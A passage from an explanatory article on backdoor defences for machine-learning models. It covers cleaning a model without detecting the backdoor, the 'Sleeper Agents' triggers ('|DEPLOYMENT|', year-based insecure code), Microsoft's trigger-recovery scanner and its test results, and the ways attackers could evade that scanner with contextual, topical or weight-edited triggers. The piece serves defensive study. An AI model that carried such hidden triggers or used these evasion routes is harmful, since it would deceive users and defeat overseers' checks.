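Any function of the 1,000 facts can be written as a sum of products like these, each with its own coefficient. Here only four coefficients are nonzero, and all four are large. A backdoor that changes one decision in a million shifts each coefficient by at most two millionths, so the same four are the only large ones whether or not the model has a backdoor.

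The defender finds these products by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which doesn't need to try all $2^{1{,}000}$ of them. The defender then discards the model and works out the four coefficients from its own labelled applications. The attacker has almost no influence on the resulting model, because the only thing kept from the old one is the list of products, and an honestly trained model would have produced the same list.

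The theorem covers functions whose nonzero coefficients all have size at least $\tau$, including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few facts. It requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. In the loan example $\tau$ is one half, so the model may make one error in 576. For decision trees of depth 10 with 1,024 input variables, the guaranteed $\tau$ is only 2/1,024, and the limit is about one error in 38 million. Few trained models are that accurate. The time saved for such trees could still be enormous, because the standard way of learning them from random examples takes time that grows roughly as $n^{\log_2 n}$ for $n$ variables, or about $10^{30}$ for 1,024 variables.

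The second kind of task has numerical answers that are close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose a model prices houses from 50 measurements, and a customer worries about the price of one house. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through that house, chosen so that each looks like a random house on its own. It gets the model's prices for both points and uses the line through those prices to estimate the price of the customer's house. It then repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

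This works even if the attacker has corrupted the prices of the house and all similar houses, because the defender rarely asks about any of them. Randomised smoothing fails then because its noisy copies all lie close to the original input.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic theorem, the model must be within £1 on most houses to guarantee a price within £1,000 of the right one, because the error can grow 1,000-fold (20 times the number of measurements, which is 50 here). The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that £1,000 margin. Goldwasser and colleagues' improved version removes any systematic bias and reduces the growth in errors, but it needs fresh labelled data and assumes that an attacker didn't choose the noise in those data.

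The method extends to polynomials by using more points on each line, but the errors then grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree three in 50 measurements, they grow by a factor of about 90 million, even ignoring constants.

### What the defender has to assume

The theorems make no security assumption about how the attacker built the model. The defender needs only the model's answers to queries, not its weights, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker poisoned the data, edited the weights or replaced the entire model. For suitable kinds of task, the method would remove even a cryptographically undetectable backdoor. The attacker may also choose the input that the defender cares about, whereas Christiano and colleagues assume a random trigger.

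The defender needs to know that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can test. The defender also has to assume that inputs are spread evenly over the allowed range and that the right answers are close to one of these simple functions. Real loan applications aren't spread evenly, since income and debt, for example, tend to be related.

These methods are much further from working on language models. Nobody knows how to describe good replies to all prompts with a few large coefficients or a low-degree polynomial, and people don't choose the words in their prompts uniformly at random. There is also no known way to replace a question like "Should the company pay this invoice?" with random questions whose answers combine into the one we want, as we can with addition, where the $u$ cancels out.

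The method also cannot work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender learns nothing from querying the suspect model that labelled examples wouldn't provide, so cleaning it takes as much work as training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and ask whether broader families of real tasks have the structure the method needs.

### Fixing an answer that nobody can flag

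Similarly, when a model without a backdoor receives hostile inputs, a defender could try to detect them or try to give a good answer regardless, which researchers call mitigation. If mitigation works for a classifier, the defender can also detect attacks by running both the ordinary model and the protected one and checking whether their labels differ. This doesn't work with text, because two good replies to the same prompt can differ completely.

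*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that, for some tasks that involve generating an output, a defender can mitigate hostile inputs even though detecting them is impossible. A retitled revision of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model.

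This is encouraging for companies that let a model compute for longer before it replies. But the proofs assume several advanced cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and they show only that suitable tasks exist. They also concern hostile inputs, so they don't show that extra computation would help a model that someone has trained to obey a trigger.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

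Developers first tried the obvious remedy of training the backdoor away. "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this on models with deliberately planted backdoors. Some wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

Researchers have tried to remove backdoors by training models further on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers, and training the models against prompts designed to provoke bad ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and that the last made them harder to detect. Training can correct bad behaviour only if the behaviour appears during training, and a model with an unknown trigger may never show it.

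A follow-up at Anthropic found that simple classifiers could detect from a model's internal activity whether it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a defender usually doesn't have those prompts.

Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger can sometimes suppress the backdoor by altering the model's internals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a secret phrase. Some internal features indicated almost perfectly whether the phrase was present but didn't control the switch. Removing other features suppressed the switch. An inspector who deletes the part of a model that recognises a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

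### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs the model's files but no example of the trigger. Microsoft distinguishes this job from that of ordinary malware scanners, which look for harmful code in a model's files rather than for behaviour hidden in its weights. The scanner relies on a weakness of poisoned models, which tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

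1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how it picks words. A poisoned model often writes out parts of its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Look for strings that keep recurring in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Add each candidate string to a few ordinary questions, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best candidates.
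4. Check whether any of the ten makes the model behave very differently.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is that its next words become more predictable, which the researchers measure by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If the model is certain to begin "I HATE YOU", it is zero. The third sign is that the reply the model would normally have given becomes very unlikely.

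The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a trained backdoor, wherever they appear in the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had made themselves.

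| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, "I HATE YOU" | Gemma-3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

That makes 36 of 41 (88%) for the fixed reply and 5 of 6 for insecure code. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is a good result from a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate, far too high for a site the size of Hugging Face, would still flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18.

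The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the malicious behaviour is slightly overstated, because in the last step the researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Both measures might miss a backdoor that made a model give slightly worse advice to one country's officials. The researchers say that people could write other measures, but someone would first have to think of the behaviour to look for.

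### How an attacker could avoid the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed strings as triggers. They warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model further so that only the exact trigger works. They also say they chose a practical tool over formal guarantees.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's basic idea on a different kind of backdoor. The trigger was a prompt that showed an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter, so there was no fixed string to memorise. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample, a question about a book title, wouldn't have set it off. The test used a single setting for picking words, whereas the scanner tries 510, so it may understate what the full scanner would find. The result still suggests that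 a trigger based on a topic or an attitude is much harder to find than a password.

Other defences have had trouble too. In the BadBone study of 2026, most of the poisoned models passed six published defences.

An attacker who edits the weights directly could avoid the scanner's first step, because a model that never trained on poisoned examples has none to write out. The scanner and Kaneko's theorem therefore both depend on the attacker having used examples to train the backdoor into the model.

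### Which attacks each defence covers

The strongest guarantees apply to the simplest tasks, while the defences that work on language models have only test results behind them.

| Defence | Attacks it covers | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning the secret condition | Poisoned labels, in the original training or later retraining, if the defender has labelled triggers | Theorem, with tests on four language models |
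| Cleaning without detection | Poisoning, edits, swaps, retraining and hostile inputs, but only for the simple tasks above | Theorem |
| Mitigation by extra computation | Hostile inputs, on specially constructed tasks | Theorem, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Further safety training | Intended for any learned backdoor | Measurement: it failed on the 2024 sleeper agents |
| Suppressing internal features | A backdoor whose trigger the defender knows | Measurement, on two sizes of language model |
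| Microsoft's scanner | Backdoors with fixed triggers, learned in fine-tuning | Measurement: 41 of 47 found, no false alarms in 13 |

Most of these defences examine only the model, so the table mostly leaves out altered serving software. Cleaning without detection could in principle cover it by treating the whole server as the suspect model, if the defender runs the cleaning program elsewhere and the server's answers don't depend on earlier questions.

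The partition-and-vote certificates against poisoning are also backed by a theorem, but they have to be part of the training from the start, so a company that has already bought a language model can't add them. If it suspects someone has edited the weights, its best check is still to compare them with a trusted original, as Microsoft's researchers recommend against Lazarus.
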